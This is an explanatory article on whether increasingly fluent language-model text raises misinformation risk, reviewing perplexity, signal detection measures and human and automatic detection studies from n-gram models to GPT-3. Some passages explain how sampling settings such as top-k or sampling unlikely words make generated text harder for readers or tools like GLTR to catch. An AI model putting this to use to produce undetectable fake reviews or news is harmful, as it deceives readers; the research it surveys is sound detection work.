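# At What Level of Fluency Does Machine-Generated Text Become a Misinformation Risk?

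## The question and how its parts are measured

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every word that could come next in a text. It writes by repeatedly picking a word according to those probabilities and adding it to the text. For decades the results were mostly incoherent. In 2019 the company OpenAI announced GPT-2, which could stay coherent for a page or more, and withheld the full version partly for fear of fake news. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) put misleading news articles first in its list of malicious uses. More than a billion people now use models far more fluent than GPT-2. If fluent text was already dangerous in 2019, the danger should be very large by now. If it wasn't, some later model may have become fluent enough to be dangerous, or there may be no such level of fluency.

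Misinformation is false or misleading content, and disinformation is misinformation spread on purpose. The level of fluency, if any, at which generated text started to add to them depends heavily on what one measures.

### From word counts to transformers

An n-gram model picks each word using counts of which words followed the previous n−1 words in some body of text. A trigram model (n = 3) uses only the last two words. Raising n helps only up to a point, because most long word sequences never occur in that body of text.

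A recurrent neural network (RNN) reads text in order and keeps a running summary of what came before. The summary can in principle preserve something from the first sentence of an article while the network generates the tenth, but in practice each new word overwrites part of the summary, and early details fade.

A transformer keeps a separate representation of each word and uses a step called self-attention to update it with information from the other words in view. A name from the first paragraph therefore stays directly available. *Language Model Behavior* (Chang and Bergen, 2023) surveys models that usually repeat this step in 10 to 100 layers and have between 100 million and 500 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. GPT-2, also a transformer, had 1.5 billion.

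### Fluency and perplexity

Fluency is the degree to which a text reads as grammatical, coherent and on topic, whether or not it is true. Language models acquired these qualities at different times. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, trained a trigram model on 40 million words of the *Wall Street Journal*. One of its sentences opens with ten words of passable English, "They also point to ninety nine point six billion dollars", then drifts to interest stores, Mexico and Brazil. GPT-2 could stay on topic for paragraphs, but OpenAI noted that it sometimes wrote about fires burning under water.

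No instrument reads fluency off a page directly. The usual stand-in is perplexity, which expresses how uncertain a model is about the next word, on average, when it meets text that it has not seen before. For a text of N words,

perplexity = P(w₁, w₂, …, w_N)^(−1/N)

where P is the probability that the model gives to the whole text. Take the four words "The mayor resigned yesterday", and suppose a model gives them, each in light of the words before it, probabilities of 1/4, 1/8, 1/4 and 1/2. The product is 1/256. The fourth root of 256 is 4, so the perplexity is 4: on average the model is as uncertain as if it had to choose among four equally likely words. Now change "yesterday" to "cheese", with a probability of 1/512. The product drops to 1/65,536 and the perplexity rises to 16. Whether any mayor actually resigned enters the calculation nowhere.

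Lower perplexity means better prediction. On newspaper text, Jurafsky and Martin measured a perplexity of 962 for a model that uses only word frequencies, 170 for one that uses the previous word, and 109 for one that uses the previous two words. GPT-2 lowered the record perplexity on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, from 99 to 8.6. OpenAI put human performance at roughly 1 to 2. The newspaper and LAMBADA figures can't be compared directly, because they come from different test texts and, as Jurafsky and Martin warn, perplexities are comparable only between models with identical vocabularies.

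Perplexity also measures how well a model predicts text, which is not quite the same as how well it writes. The same model produces noticeably different prose depending on whether the software always picks the most likely next word or chooses at random among the likely ones, even though its perplexity stays the same. Chang and Bergen found that better prediction goes with better grammar across models of different sizes, but that the relation is unclear among models of the same size. Perplexity is therefore a rough measure of fluency, though less rough than the number of parameters.

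### Authorship is not truth

Discussions of machine-written misinformation often conflate four outcomes: a text passes as human, readers believe it, it changes their minds, and it causes harm at scale. Each can occur without the next. A post can pass as human even though no one believes it, and readers can believe an article without changing their minds because they already agreed with it. A persuasive essay does little damage if only forty people see it.

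Whether a machine wrote a text and whether the text is false are separate questions, and the most common mistake is to confuse them. A model can turn a correct set of football results into a correct match report, and people wrote hoaxes for centuries before language models existed. Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Can Humans Tell?*, point out that many experiments make this mistake by asking only whether an item is real or fake. A machine's paraphrase of a true story then counts as fake, although it misinforms nobody. Their study crossed human and machine origin with real and fake content, and gave participants separate sliders from 0 to 100, one from certainly machine to certainly human and another from certainly fake to certainly legitimate. A participant could therefore rate a text as both probably machine-written and probably accurate.

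When readers can no longer spot machine text, they lose a clue about where a text came from. How much this harms them depends on how often machine text is false, which the scores in detection studies don't measure.

### Measuring source detection

Source detection is a reader's judgment of whether a person or a machine wrote a text. The simplest score is accuracy, the share of judgments that are right. If half the texts come from machines, guessing scores 50%, the chance level. This benchmark changes with the share of machine-written texts. About 98% of the texts in Loth and colleagues' study came from machines, so a participant who called everything machine-written would have been right 98% of the time. The researchers compared average slider positions, which avoid this particular problem.

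Readers also tend to judge text as human. In *Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled* (2019), crowd workers judged whether passages were "definitely" or "possibly" written by a human or a machine. Each passage was equally likely to be either, but more than 70% of the "definitely" votes were for "human". Low accuracy in such a group could mean that the workers saw no difference, or that they saw one but still answered "human" for most texts when unsure.

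Signal detection theory, which dates from the 1950s, pulls the two apart. Suppose that each text leaves the reader with some impression of how machine-like it is. The impression varies from text to text but runs higher, on average, for machine text. The reader answers "machine" whenever it passes a private cut-off. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d prime"), is the distance between the average impression of machine text and the average impression of human text, in standard deviations. A more suspicious reader has a lower cut-off, but the distance stays the same. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the formula

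d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(F)

H, the hit rate, is the share of machine-written texts that the reader labels as machine-written. F, the false-alarm rate, is the share of human-written texts that the reader labels as machine-written. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A d′ of 0 means the reader cannot tell the two kinds of text apart.

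A neutral reader who labels 69% of machine texts and 31% of human texts "machine" gets 69% right on an even mix. A trusting reader, who needs strong evidence before choosing that label, gives it to 31% of machine texts and 7% of human texts and gets 62% right. Both have a d′ of about 1, so they are about equally able to tell the texts apart even though their accuracy differs by seven points.

The same problem occurs in real data. In *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction*, Yan, Jin and colleagues (2026) placed undisclosed AI agents in small online teams and afterwards asked participants which teammates were machines. Participants answered "AI" for 31.7% of the AI teammates and 27.6% of the human ones. The resulting d′ of 0.117 (95% confidence interval −0.007 to 0.257) is not reliably above zero. Accuracy would have been misleading here.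 Excluding "not sure" answers, participants were right 54% of the time, which is slightly above 50%, but answering "human" every time would have scored 56% because more than half of the teammates were human.

### Why 76% can mean two different things

In some studies, readers see one text and judge whether a human or a machine wrote it. In others, they see a human text and a machine text side by side and judge which is which. The second task is easier because readers can compare the two texts.

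For single texts, an unbiased reader puts the cut-off halfway between the two averages, at a distance of d′/2 from each, and is right with probability Φ(d′/2), where Φ turns a position on the normal curve back into a proportion. *Relating Approach-to-Target and Detection Tasks in Animal Psychoacoustics* uses the same conversion for yes-or-no hearing tests. For pairs, the reader picks the text that seems more machine-like. The difference between two impressions averages d′ but has a spread of √2, since both impressions vary, so the reader is right with probability Φ(d′/√2). Landy, in *Signal Detection Theory*, reaches the same result geometrically. Turning the formulas around gives d′ from an accuracy p:

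- single texts: d′ = 2·Φ⁻¹(p)
- pairs: d′ = √2·Φ⁻¹(p)

| Accuracy | d′ if readers judged single texts | d′ if readers chose within a pair |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| 70% | 1.05 | 0.74 |
| 76% | 1.41 | 1.00 |
| 90% | 2.56 | 1.81 |

An accuracy of 76% on single texts thus corresponds to a d′ of 1.41, while 76% on pairs corresponds to only 1.00. *Developing Bayesian adaptive methods for estimating sensitivity thresholds* (Lesmes, Lu and colleagues, 2015) likewise gives roughly 76% for an unbiased choice between two intervals at a d′ of 1. A reader with a d′ of 1 scores 76% on pairs but 69% on single texts. Comparing a study that used pairs with one that used single texts a few years later could therefore suggest a seven-point fall in human detection when only the test format had changed. Single texts are also closer to ordinary life, since people scrolling through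 a feed don't get a human-written version of each post for comparison.

The conversions are approximate. They assume that impressions of human and machine text follow normal curves of equal width, and Stanislaw and Todorov call the equal-width assumption particularly suspect. The conversions also assume that readers don't lean toward either answer. The trusting reader does, so the single-text formula converts that reader's 62% into a d′ of 0.61, when the true value is about 1. Where a study publishes hit and false-alarm rates, it is better to start from those.

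### Measuring belief, persuasion and harm

A credibility score is readers' rating of how believable, accurate and clear a text is, without asking them who wrote it. It has no chance level, so a 5 out of 7 means little until a comparison text, usually a human-written article on the same subject, has its own score. Credibility can vary independently of detection, and Yan and colleagues' study of teams offers a hint of this. Participants could not reliably identify the machines, yet they gave them slightly lower trust ratings than the humans, 5.22 against 5.47 on average. Behaviour made a larger difference than identity, with agents instructed to be supportive averaging 5.57 and contrarian ones 4.87.

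Persuasive effect is the average change in stated opinion that reading a message causes, compared with a control group. Researchers randomly assign people to read the message or not, then ask everyone the same question. If support for a policy averages 48 on a 100-point scale in the control group and 53 among the readers, the effect is 5 points. Random assignment makes this the best of the measures at isolating cause, but it captures only what people say, often minutes after reading a message the experimenter gave them. It doesn't show whether they would have read the message on their own or whether the change lasts.

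No laboratory test measures harm at scale. The nearest usable concept is uplift, which is what an actor can do with a model beyond what they could do without it. A propaganda office with twenty competent writers may gain little from a model that writes as well as they do, apart from savings on wages. One person trying to run fifty accounts in a foreign language may gain a great deal from the same model. OpenAI was partly warning about uplift in 2019 when it described technologies reducing the cost of fake content. Estimating uplift requires evidence on costs and on what campaigns have done, plus a judgment about what they would have done without the model. That judgment is always partly a guess, because nobody can rerun a campaign to check.

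### Two hypotheses

The first hypothesis is that risk rises in proportion to fluency. Every improvement makes generated text somewhat more useful to a deceiver, so the risk doesn't begin with any particular model. The second is that risk stays low until models reach a threshold, where a small further gain in capability greatly increases it. For instance, a deceiver might have almost no use for clumsy fakes but find passable ones very useful.

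In principle, one can test this by putting a series of increasingly fluent models through the same experiment and looking at the shape of the results, but that shape depends on the units. Suppose that readers' sensitivity, d′, falls in equal steps from 4 to 3, 2, 1 and 0 as models improve. Accuracy on single texts then goes 98%, 93%, 84%, 69%, 50%. The first step lowers accuracy by about 4 points and the last by 19, so a graph of accuracy looks nearly flat at first and then drops steeply, even though sensitivity fell at a constant rate. The scale of the horizontal axis also affects the shape. GPT-2 had more than ten times the parameters of its predecessor, and a trend that looks straight when each tenfold increase counts as one step flattens out quickly when plotted against the raw number of parameters.

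A real jump in one measure can also occur without a jump in the others. Readers might lose the ability to recognise machine text within a single generation of models without believing more false stories. A threshold in detection is therefore weak evidence for a threshold in harm, and the hypotheses need testing separately for detection, credibility, persuasion and uplift.

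## Telling machine text from human text, from n-grams to GPT-2

### Shannon's approximations to English

In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, Shannon (1948) generated text from an n-gram model by hand, using a book. To imitate English with word pairs, he picked a word at random, turned to another page, read until he found the same word, and wrote down the word after it. He then looked for that new word on another page, and so on. This gave each word roughly its natural chance of following the one before, without his having to compile a table of counts. He made a series of samples, each of which used more of the statistics of English.

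| How Shannon chose the next letter or word | How the sample begins |
|---|---|
| 26 letters and a space, all equally likely | XFOML RXKHRJFFJUJ ZLPWCFWKCYJ |
| Letters, given the previous letter | ON IE ANTSOUTINYS ARE T INCTORE |
| Letters, given the previous two letters | IN NO IST LAT WHEY CRATICT FROURE |
| Words, by how common they are | REPRESENTING AND SPEEDILY IS AN GOOD APT |
| Words, given the previous word | THE HEAD AND IN FRONTAL ATTACK ON AN ENGLISH WRITER |

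Shannon noticed that the samples stay coherent over about twice the range used to generate them. With word pairs, most runs of four words would fit into an ordinary sentence, and he thought one run of ten was quite reasonable. Longer passages stop making sense. The last sample moves from the frontal attack to "another method for the letters" because the attack no longer influences which words are chosen.

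Word sequences quickly become rare as they get longer. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 100 million pairs, a trillion triples and 10²⁸ seven-word sequences, and no library contains more than a tiny fraction of the seven-word sequences. When a six-word sequence does appear in the source text, it has often appeared only once, so the model has just one possible next word and copies it. An n-gram model therefore tends to copy its source text when n is large, while its output drifts off topic when n is small.

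Badaskar, Agarwal and Arora (2008), in *Identifying Real or Fake Articles*, trained a trigram model on transcripts of broadcast news, generated fake articles with it, and built a classifier to tell the fakes from real transcripts. The classifier sorted 87% of the test articles correctly. In earlier trials, a classifier that used only a grammar score was right 60.5% of the time, and one that used only measures of whether words and sentences belonged to the same topic was right 79.5% of the time. Some of that gap may come from the grammar software, which was trained on newspaper prose, not on transcripts in capital letters. Still, the result fits Shannon's samples, and trigram news is recognizable mainly because it doesn't stay on topic.

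### What early generators got past readers

There seem to be only anecdotes, and no controlled studies, about whether readers can pick out trigram prose. In the 1980s Rob Pike, Bruce Ellis and Don P. Mitchell ran a trigram program under the name Mark V. Shaney, a pun on "Markov chain", the mathematical term for this kind of process. The program remixed posts from net.singles, a discussion group on the early network Usenet, and posted the results there. Many readers took Shaney for an odd but real person. Nobody counted how many did, or how many suspected that eccentric human posters weren't real.

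SCIgen is a more famous case but a weaker one. In 2005 three MIT students used it to write a nonsensical computer science paper, which a conference accepted. Unlike an n-gram model, SCIgen fills slots in hand-written sentence patterns with random jargon, so every sentence is grammatical by construction. The conference also didn't review the paper, so its acceptance is poor evidence that the text fooled any expert who read it.

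Hovy (2016), in *The Enemy in Your Own Camp*, tested much longer n-grams in a proper experiment. He trained a 7-gram model on about 111,000 reviews from the site Trustpilot, taking account of the reviewer's age and gender and the type of business. He then asked 76 online judges to label 200 reviews, half of them generated, as real or fake. The judges answered "real" 87% of the time. Hovy scored them with F1, a kind of average of precision (the share of their "real" labels that were right) and recall (the share of real reviews they labelled "real"), and got about 65 out of 100. Judges who chose "real" at random 87% of the time would have scored about 64, so the result was barely better than chance. Working back from the published figures gives an accuracy of roughly 52%.

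N-gram text could pass as human in 2016, but some of the generated reviews that fooled the judges may have been very close to what customers had written. Hovy warned that the more information about the reviewer a model of this kind uses, the fewer examples it can count, and the likelier it is to reproduce its training text. He also kept only the generated reviews the model was least uncertain about.

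Morales, Sun and Yan (2013), in *Synthetic Review Spamming and Defense*, had already shown that copied text can fool readers without any language model. Their program took a real hotel review and replaced each sentence with the most similar sentence from some other review. Ten volunteers misjudged about 48% of the reviews they read. The sample is small, but because people had written every sentence, the result is a reason not to treat reader detection as a direct measure of a model's fluency. Copied sentences can't easily describe a new event, though, which a fabricated news story has to do.

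### Recurrent networks and restaurant reviews

A recurrent network can continue a sequence that never occurred in its training data because it works from a running summary instead of looking up counts. In *Automated Crowdturfing Attacks and Defenses in Online Review Systems*, Yao, Viswanath and colleagues (2017) used a network that writes one character at a time. They trained it on 617,000 five-star Yelp restaurant reviews, which took about 72 hours on a single machine. A second program then replaced food words in the generated reviews with ones that suited the target restaurant, so that an Italian restaurant wouldn't be praised for its sushi.

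The researchers varied a setting called temperature, which controls how adventurous the choices are. If the network gives character k a score of oₖ, the probability of choosing it is

P(k) = exp(oₖ/T) / Σⱼ exp(oⱼ/T)

where T is the temperature and the sum runs over all characters. Suppose that two characters have scores of 2 and 1. At T = 1 the first is 2.7 times as likely as the second, at T = 0.5 it is 7.4 times as likely, and at T = 0.1 about 22,000 times. Low temperatures gave reviews in which the service was always great, the food was always great and the staff were always friendly. At a temperature of 1.0 one reviewer found a veggie burger "so delicious that I didn't spell it".

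In the main test, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, received a restaurant's name, its description and 20 reviews. Between zero and five of the reviews came from the network, an average of 12.5%, which was roughly the share that Yelp's own filter had marked as fake. The workers marked the reviews they thought were fake. The researchers collected 600 surveys, covering 40 restaurants and five temperatures, and threw out six because the workers had failed to mark a string of random characters. The network's reviews were hardest to detect at a temperature of 0.7, where workers caught 16.2% of them and 40.6% of the reviews they marked were machine-written.

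Yao and colleagues concluded that readers largely couldn't distinguish the machine reviews from real ones. Their numbers support a slightly weaker conclusion, that the workers had some ability to tell them apart but rarely marked a review as fake. With an average of 2.5 machine reviews in every 20, a 40.6% success rate implies that they marked only about 3% of the genuine reviews and nearly five times that share of the machine ones. This corresponds to a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.8. An unbiased reader with the same sensitivity would be right on about 66% of reviews in an even mix. The distinction hardly matters to a restaurant owner buying fake reviews, since five out of six went undetected.

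A further round of surveys rated the usefulness of the reviews from 1 to 5. Machine reviews that the workers had taken for real averaged 3.15, against 3.28 for genuine ones. This comparison leaves out the machine reviews that workers had spotted, presumably the worst, so it somewhat overstates how useful the network's reviews were.

Reviews are easier for a weak language model to imitate than news articles. They are short enough that a recurrent network still retains the opening when it reaches the end. They also use a small stock of phrases, contain few facts that a stranger could check, and come from people who often can't spell. Workers in the Yelp study were more bothered by repetition than by small spelling or grammar errors. A news article has to keep its names, places and order of events consistent for several hundred words, and Yao and colleagues acknowledged that recurrent networks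 still fell short on longer texts. Machine-generated reviews therefore became hard to tell from human ones some years before machine-generated news did.

Everett, Nurse and Erola (2016), in *The Anatomy of Online Deception*, also found that the topic matters. Short automated comments on light topics such as entertainment fooled people considerably more often than comments on science. Ordinary internet users were twice as likely as security researchers to be fooled. But each group had only three judges, as Durusau (2016) complained in a blog post about the paper, so the exact ratios deserve little weight.

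### Readers against GPT-2

GPT-2 didn't have to be restricted to a narrow subject. *Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled*, by Ippolito, Duckworth and colleagues, tested readers on passages from the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. The human-written passages came from the same kind of web pages OpenAI had used to train the model, so readers couldn't rely on one source being more formal than the other.

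Each reader first judged whether a human or a machine had written an excerpt of 16 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The reader judged again each time the excerpt roughly doubled in length, up to 192 tokens, a paragraph or two. Humans wrote 150 of the passages and machines generated the other 150. The crowd workers got about 50% right even at full length, but their accuracy is hard to interpret because they leaned strongly toward answering "human".

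The researchers then recruited university students and went through ten examples with them as a group. The students averaged 71.4% on the longest excerpts, and the best of them reached 85% or more. They were also much less trusting, and 52% of their "definitely" votes were for "human". If they leaned toward neither answer, 71.4% corresponds to a d′ of about 1.1. The ten examples don't necessarily explain all of the improvement, because university students and anonymous workers paid by the task probably also differ in patience and reading habits. The students also disagreed about what machine text looks like, and two picked at random gave the same answer on only 59% of excerpts.

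Readers told machine text from human text more accurately when they saw more of it. On short excerpts, most of their mistakes were taking machine text for human, while at full length the two kinds of mistake were closer to equal in number. Readers usually recognized GPT-2's text by problems with its meaning. One passage drifted between subjects and described Atlanta as the information hub of the nation's capital. A blander machine passage about enrolment at art academies had no such obvious errors, and readers took it for human. They also mistook human writing for machine text, often because stripping out the web formatting had left stray captions and broken lines.

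### Choosing words that fool people

The odd claims about Atlanta depend partly on how the software draws words from the model. At any step, almost all of GPT-2's 50,000 or so tokens are poor choices, but their small probabilities add up. If these unlikely tokens share 4% of the probability at each step, a 192-token passage drawn from the full list will contain about eight of them. A single bad one can spoil the rest of a paragraph, because the model continues from its own mistake.

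Two common methods cut off this tail. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. Nucleus sampling, or top-p, keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Suppose a model gives "on" a probability of 0.30 after "The mayor resigned", "after" 0.25, "in" 0.15 and "from" 0.10, with thousands of other words sharing the remaining 0.20. Top-k with k = 3 chooses among "on", "after" and "in". Nucleus sampling with p = 0.8 also allows "from". If the model gives "Britain" a probability of 0.97 after "the United Kingdom of Great", nucleus sampling keeps only that word, while top-k still keeps three.

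Ippolito and colleagues compared top-k with k = 40, nucleus sampling with p = 0.96, and sampling from the full list. They tested the students alongside an automatic detector, made by further training, or fine-tuning, Google's language model BERT on up to 250,000 machine passages and as many human ones for each sampling method. The table shows accuracy on 192-token passages, where guessing would score 50%.

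| Sampling method | Students | BERT detector |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k, k = 40 | 64% | 88% |
| Nucleus, p = 0.96 | 77% | 81% |
| Full list | 71% | 79% |

Top-k text was the hardest for the students to identify and the easiest for the detector. Top-k sampling excludes unlikely words, which removes the strange choices that readers notice, but human writers also use unlikely words, so text without any has an unnatural distribution. At the start of a passage, the 500 most common tokens accounted for 80% of the probability under top-k, while in human text and the other two methods that share was spread over at least 1,100 tokens. Readers don't keep track of word frequencies, but a classifier can learn them. The one trained on top-k text passed 80% accuracy with excerpts of only 16 tokens, which were too short for the students to find much wrong.

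The trade-off is less consistent than it appears from the top row. The students did slightly better on nucleus text than on text from the full list, though the researchers treated the two as equally hard. In the Yelp study, raising the temperature made reviews harder to catch, both for people and for a classifier that relied on features such as sentence length and positive words, because the low-temperature reviews were so repetitive that both caught them easily. A writer of fakes can avoid some obvious faults without leaving more statistical traces, but only up to a point.

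Detectors could fail when the generator's sampling setting changed. One trained on top-k passages was right on about 44% of passages that the same model sampled from its full vocabulary, which is worse than guessing. A detector trained on nucleus text scored between 78% and 81% on all three sampling methods. A platform doesn't know which setting its opponent has chosen, so consistent accuracy across settings is more useful than a high score on any one of them.

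### Helping readers see the statistics

Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush (2019), in *GLTR*, tried to show readers the traces directly. Their tool runs a text through a small version of GPT-2 and finds how high each word ranked among the model's predictions at that point. It colours a word green if it ranked in the top 10, yellow if in the top 100, red if in the top 1,000, and purple otherwise. Machine text comes out mostly green and yellow, while human text has more red and purple because people often pick a word the model ranks low even where the obvious one would do. In the researchers' samples, human texts used words from outside the top 100 about 2.4 times as often as generated texts did.

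They tested the tool on 35 students in a university course on language processing. Each student judged five texts without the colours, had a short tutorial, and then judged five more with them, at 90 seconds per text. Accuracy rose from 54.2% to 72.3%. Three of every five texts were machine-written, so a student who called every text fake would have scored 60%, better than the group did without the colours. The coloured texts always came second, so some of the gain could come from practice. An 18-point gain over five texts is more than practice would usually produce, but a control group that did both rounds without colours would have shown how much practice contributed.

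The same experiment also gives evidence about genre. One of the machine texts in each round came from Heliograf, a system that the *Washington Post* used to write up local sports results and elections. Without the colours, students trusted Heliograf's paragraphs 68.6% of the time and GPT-2's 51.4% of the time. Heliograf writes only a few routine kinds of report, but a routine sports report doesn't require GPT-2's range of subjects.

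GLTR's success depended partly on the texts it was tested on. The GPT-2 texts in the student test used a temperature of 0.7, which favours the likely words that GLTR marks in green. Gehrmann and colleagues pointed out that someone could evade the tool by sampling more unlikely words, though the text would be less coherent. They also turned the colour counts into an automatic classifier and got an AUC of 0.87. AUC is the chance that a classifier rates a random machine text as more machine-like than a random human one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. When Ippolito and colleagues tried the same kind of classifier with ordinary web writing as the human text, the AUC fell to between 0.52 and 0.56. They attributed the difference to GLTR's human texts, which came from children's books, newspapers and scientific abstracts and so differed from GPT-2's output in many ways besides having a human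 author.

### Automatic detectors as the models grew

OpenAI tested its own detectors on GPT-2, which it released in several sizes during 2019. The simplest detector used logistic regression, which adds up weighted evidence from the words in a text. According to *GPT-Sentinel* (2023), it was right 88% of the time on the version with 124 million parameters and 74% of the time on the version with 1.5 billion. If it misclassified human and machine text equally often, d′ fell from about 2.3 to 1.3. The larger model's word choice was closer to people's, so word counts were less useful for telling them apart.

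A stronger detector recovered most of the lost accuracy. OpenAI fine-tuned RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, and it identified text from the largest GPT-2 with about 95% accuracy. At the end of 2019, a trained detector could usually recognise GPT-2 text, students with some preparation were right about 70% of the time, and crowd workers did about as well as chance. How detectable a text is depends on who or what is judging it, and greater fluency didn't weaken every detector at the same rate.

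Even 95% accuracy is less useful on a social network than it sounds. Suppose 1% of 10,000 posts are machine-written, and a detector catches 95% of those but also flags 5% of the human posts. It flags 95 machine posts and 495 human ones, so about five in six flagged posts were written by people. A moderator can use such a score to choose which posts to review, but the score alone doesn't justify deleting them.

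These accuracies all date from 2019 and apply to GPT-2, and the detectors had been trained on large amounts of its output. In January 2023 OpenAI released a detector meant to recognise text from many models. In OpenAI's own evaluation, it caught 26% of machine-written texts and wrongly flagged 9% of human-written ones, a d′ of about 0.7. OpenAI withdrew it that July because of its low accuracy. By 2025 the best commercial detectors did far better on long, unedited passages, but short texts, which include most social media posts, remained harder to classify.

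## Telling machine text from human text, from GPT-3 to 2026

### The GPT-3 news quiz

In 2020 OpenAI introduced GPT-3, a transformer with 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. OpenAI also trained seven smaller versions, the smallest with 125 million parameters, and tested readers on text from all eight. Because the training method, headlines and questions stayed the same, the results come unusually close to isolating the effect of model size on readers' ability to detect machine text.

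The researchers took 25 headlines and subtitles from the news site newser.com. The matching articles averaged 215 words, and none were in the models' training data. Each model received three earlier news articles as examples, followed by one of the headlines, and generated an article of about 200 words. A program selected and formatted the output, so nobody could pick the best attempts by hand. About 80 people in the United States took part for each model. Under each headline they saw either the real article or the model's, and they rated it on a five-point scale from "very likely written by a human" to "very likely written by a machine", with "I don't know" in the middle.

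To check whether participants were making an effort, OpenAI ran the same quiz with deliberately bad articles. These came from a model with 160 million parameters that received no examples and chose its words more randomly than usual. In the table, accuracy is the share of correct answers, excluding "I don't know" answers. The last column converts accuracy into a sensitivity (d′), assuming readers leaned toward neither answer.

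| Parameters | Accuracy | 95% interval | "I don't know" | Approximate d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million, deliberately bad | 86% | 83–90% | 3.6% | 2.2 |
| 125 million | 76% | 72–80% | 4.9% | 1.4 |
| 350 million | 61% | 58–65% | 6.0% | 0.6 |
| 760 million | 68% | 64–72% | 8.7% | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 62% | 59–65% | 7.5% | 0.6 |
| 2.7 billion | 62% | 58–65% | 7.1% | 0.6 |
| 6.7 billion | 60% | 56–63% | 6.2% | 0.5 |
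| 13 billion | 55% | 52–58% | 7.1% | 0.3 |
| 175 billion | 52% | 49–54% | 7.8% | 0.1 |

Participants spent more time on each article as the models grew, so carelessness doesn't explain the decline. OpenAI fitted a smooth curve to the scores, but the steps between them are uneven. The largest drop, 15 points, came between the two smallest models, both much smaller than the full GPT-2. Accuracy then rose from 61% to 68% when the model doubled in size. That rise is larger than chance differences between two groups of 80 people would usually produce. However, the intervals in the table account for chance variation in who took the quiz but not in the articles. Each score depends on just 25 headlines, so a model that happened to write bad articles for a few of them would look easier to detect than it really was.

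Some articles were much easier to identify than others. The easiest of GPT-3's articles, about a tuxedo that the actor Joaquin Phoenix had promised to keep wearing, got 61% correct answers. The hardest got 12%, so nearly nine in ten of the readers who gave an answer thought a journalist had written it. That article reported that the United Methodist Church had agreed to split over gay marriage, and added that an earlier split in 1968 had created the Evangelical United Brethren Church. In fact, that church merged with the Methodists in 1968. GPT-3 had to make up the details because it was given only the headline and subtitle.

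OpenAI then tested longer articles, using 12 Reuters world news stories averaging 569 words and GPT-3 versions averaging 498. Two more groups of about 80 people scored 88% on deliberately bad articles and 52% on GPT-3's, with an interval of 48% to 57%. Longer excerpts had helped students catch GPT-2, but the extra 300 words made no visible difference with GPT-3. Twelve stories are a small sample, though, and an accuracy of 57%, the top of the interval, would still be a d′ of about 0.35.

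### What a score of 50% leaves open

When half the texts are machine-written, an accuracy of 50% means that readers answer "machine" equally often for both kinds of text. Their d′ is then zero, even if they favor one answer. The result for the largest GPT-3 therefore can't be explained solely by readers' tendency to assume a text is human. But the result comes from one group of people doing one task, and other readers might still be able to tell the texts apart.

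Clark, August and colleagues (2021), in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, found much the same with a different population and more kinds of text. They collected 50 stories, 50 local news articles and 50 recipes written by humans, and generated the same number of each with GPT-2 and with GPT-3. Each of 780 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers rated five texts of just over 100 words, all from one genre, with any machine texts coming from only one model. Workers were right 57.9% of the time when the machine texts came from GPT-2, close to the 62% that OpenAI measured for a model of similar size, and 49.9% of the time when they came from GPT-3. They labelled about 48% of GPT-2's texts and 32% of the human ones "machine", a d′ of roughly 0.4. For GPT-3, both shares were about 35%, so the workers showed no detectable sensitivity to the difference.

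The workers' explanations suggest that they did so badly because they were looking for the faults of much older software. Clark and colleagues sorted 150 of the explanations and found nearly twice as many remarks about form as about content. Workers mentioned spelling, grammar and punctuation most, though GPT-3 rarely got these wrong. One explained that AI usually "has terrible grammer". Workers cited both formal language and errors as proof of a human author in some answers and of a machine in others.

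Correcting their expectations helped only a little. A further 1,170 workers received one of three short kinds of training before judging GPT-3's texts:

- Written advice to watch for repetition and factual mistakes and to ignore grammar and style. Accuracy was 52%.
- Three practice texts, each followed by the right answer and an explanation. Accuracy was 55%.
- Three practice pairs, with a human text and a machine text from the same prompt. Accuracy was 53%.

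Only the practice texts gave a statistically significant improvement overall, and it wasn't significant within any single genre. Most of the improvement came from stories, with a gain of 8.6 points compared with 1.9 for news. The proportion of remarks about content doubled, so the workers had started looking in a more sensible place, but they still disagreed about what they saw there. Three examples are very little practice, so the experiment shows only that a few minutes of instruction isn't enough to make crowd workers good at recognizing machine text. It didn't test the effect of reading machine text for weeks.

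### Errors that readers can find

Readers may also do better if asked to find mistakes instead of guessing the author. In *Is GPT-3 Text Indistinguishable from Human Text?*, Dou, Forbes and colleagues (2021) had crowd workers mark every faulty stretch of text in paragraphs of English news, some human-written and some machine-written. They developed ten categories of error through several rounds of trials with ordinary readers, including redundancy, incoherence and common-sense mistakes. The workers marked more than 41,000 stretches, and the marks differed measurably between human writing and the output of models of several sizes, including GPT-3 in fourteen configurations. Larger models made fewer common-sense mistakes, but their mathematics had not improved in the same way.

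This rules out the strongest reading of the 52% result, that GPT-3's news had become the same as a journalist's. But readers still might not be able to use the errors to tell whether a machine wrote a particular article. Suppose that readers mark an average of three errors in a machine paragraph and two in a human one, and that both counts typically vary by two from one paragraph to the next. The difference would be unmistakable over thousands of paragraphs, but a reader judging a single paragraph would be right only 60% of the time (a d′ of 0.5), because many human paragraphs would have as many errors as machine ones.

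Dugan, Ippolito and colleagues (2022), in *Real or Fake Text?*, turned detection into a game, which let them follow the same people over many rounds. Players saw a passage one sentence at a time. A person had written the opening, and in most rounds a model had written the rest, starting before the tenth sentence. Players had to stop at the first machine-written sentence. They earned five points for stopping there, four for stopping one sentence late, and so on down to zero. Stopping too early earned nothing. The players were students in a university course on artificial intelligence, and the researchers had 21,646 guesses after filtering.

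Players picked the exact sentence 23.4% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. Some were consistently much better than others, and the top 10% of players agreed with each other more than the rest did, as one would expect if they had learned to notice the same real faults. Recipes were the easiest genre, partly because players could check each step against the ingredient list.

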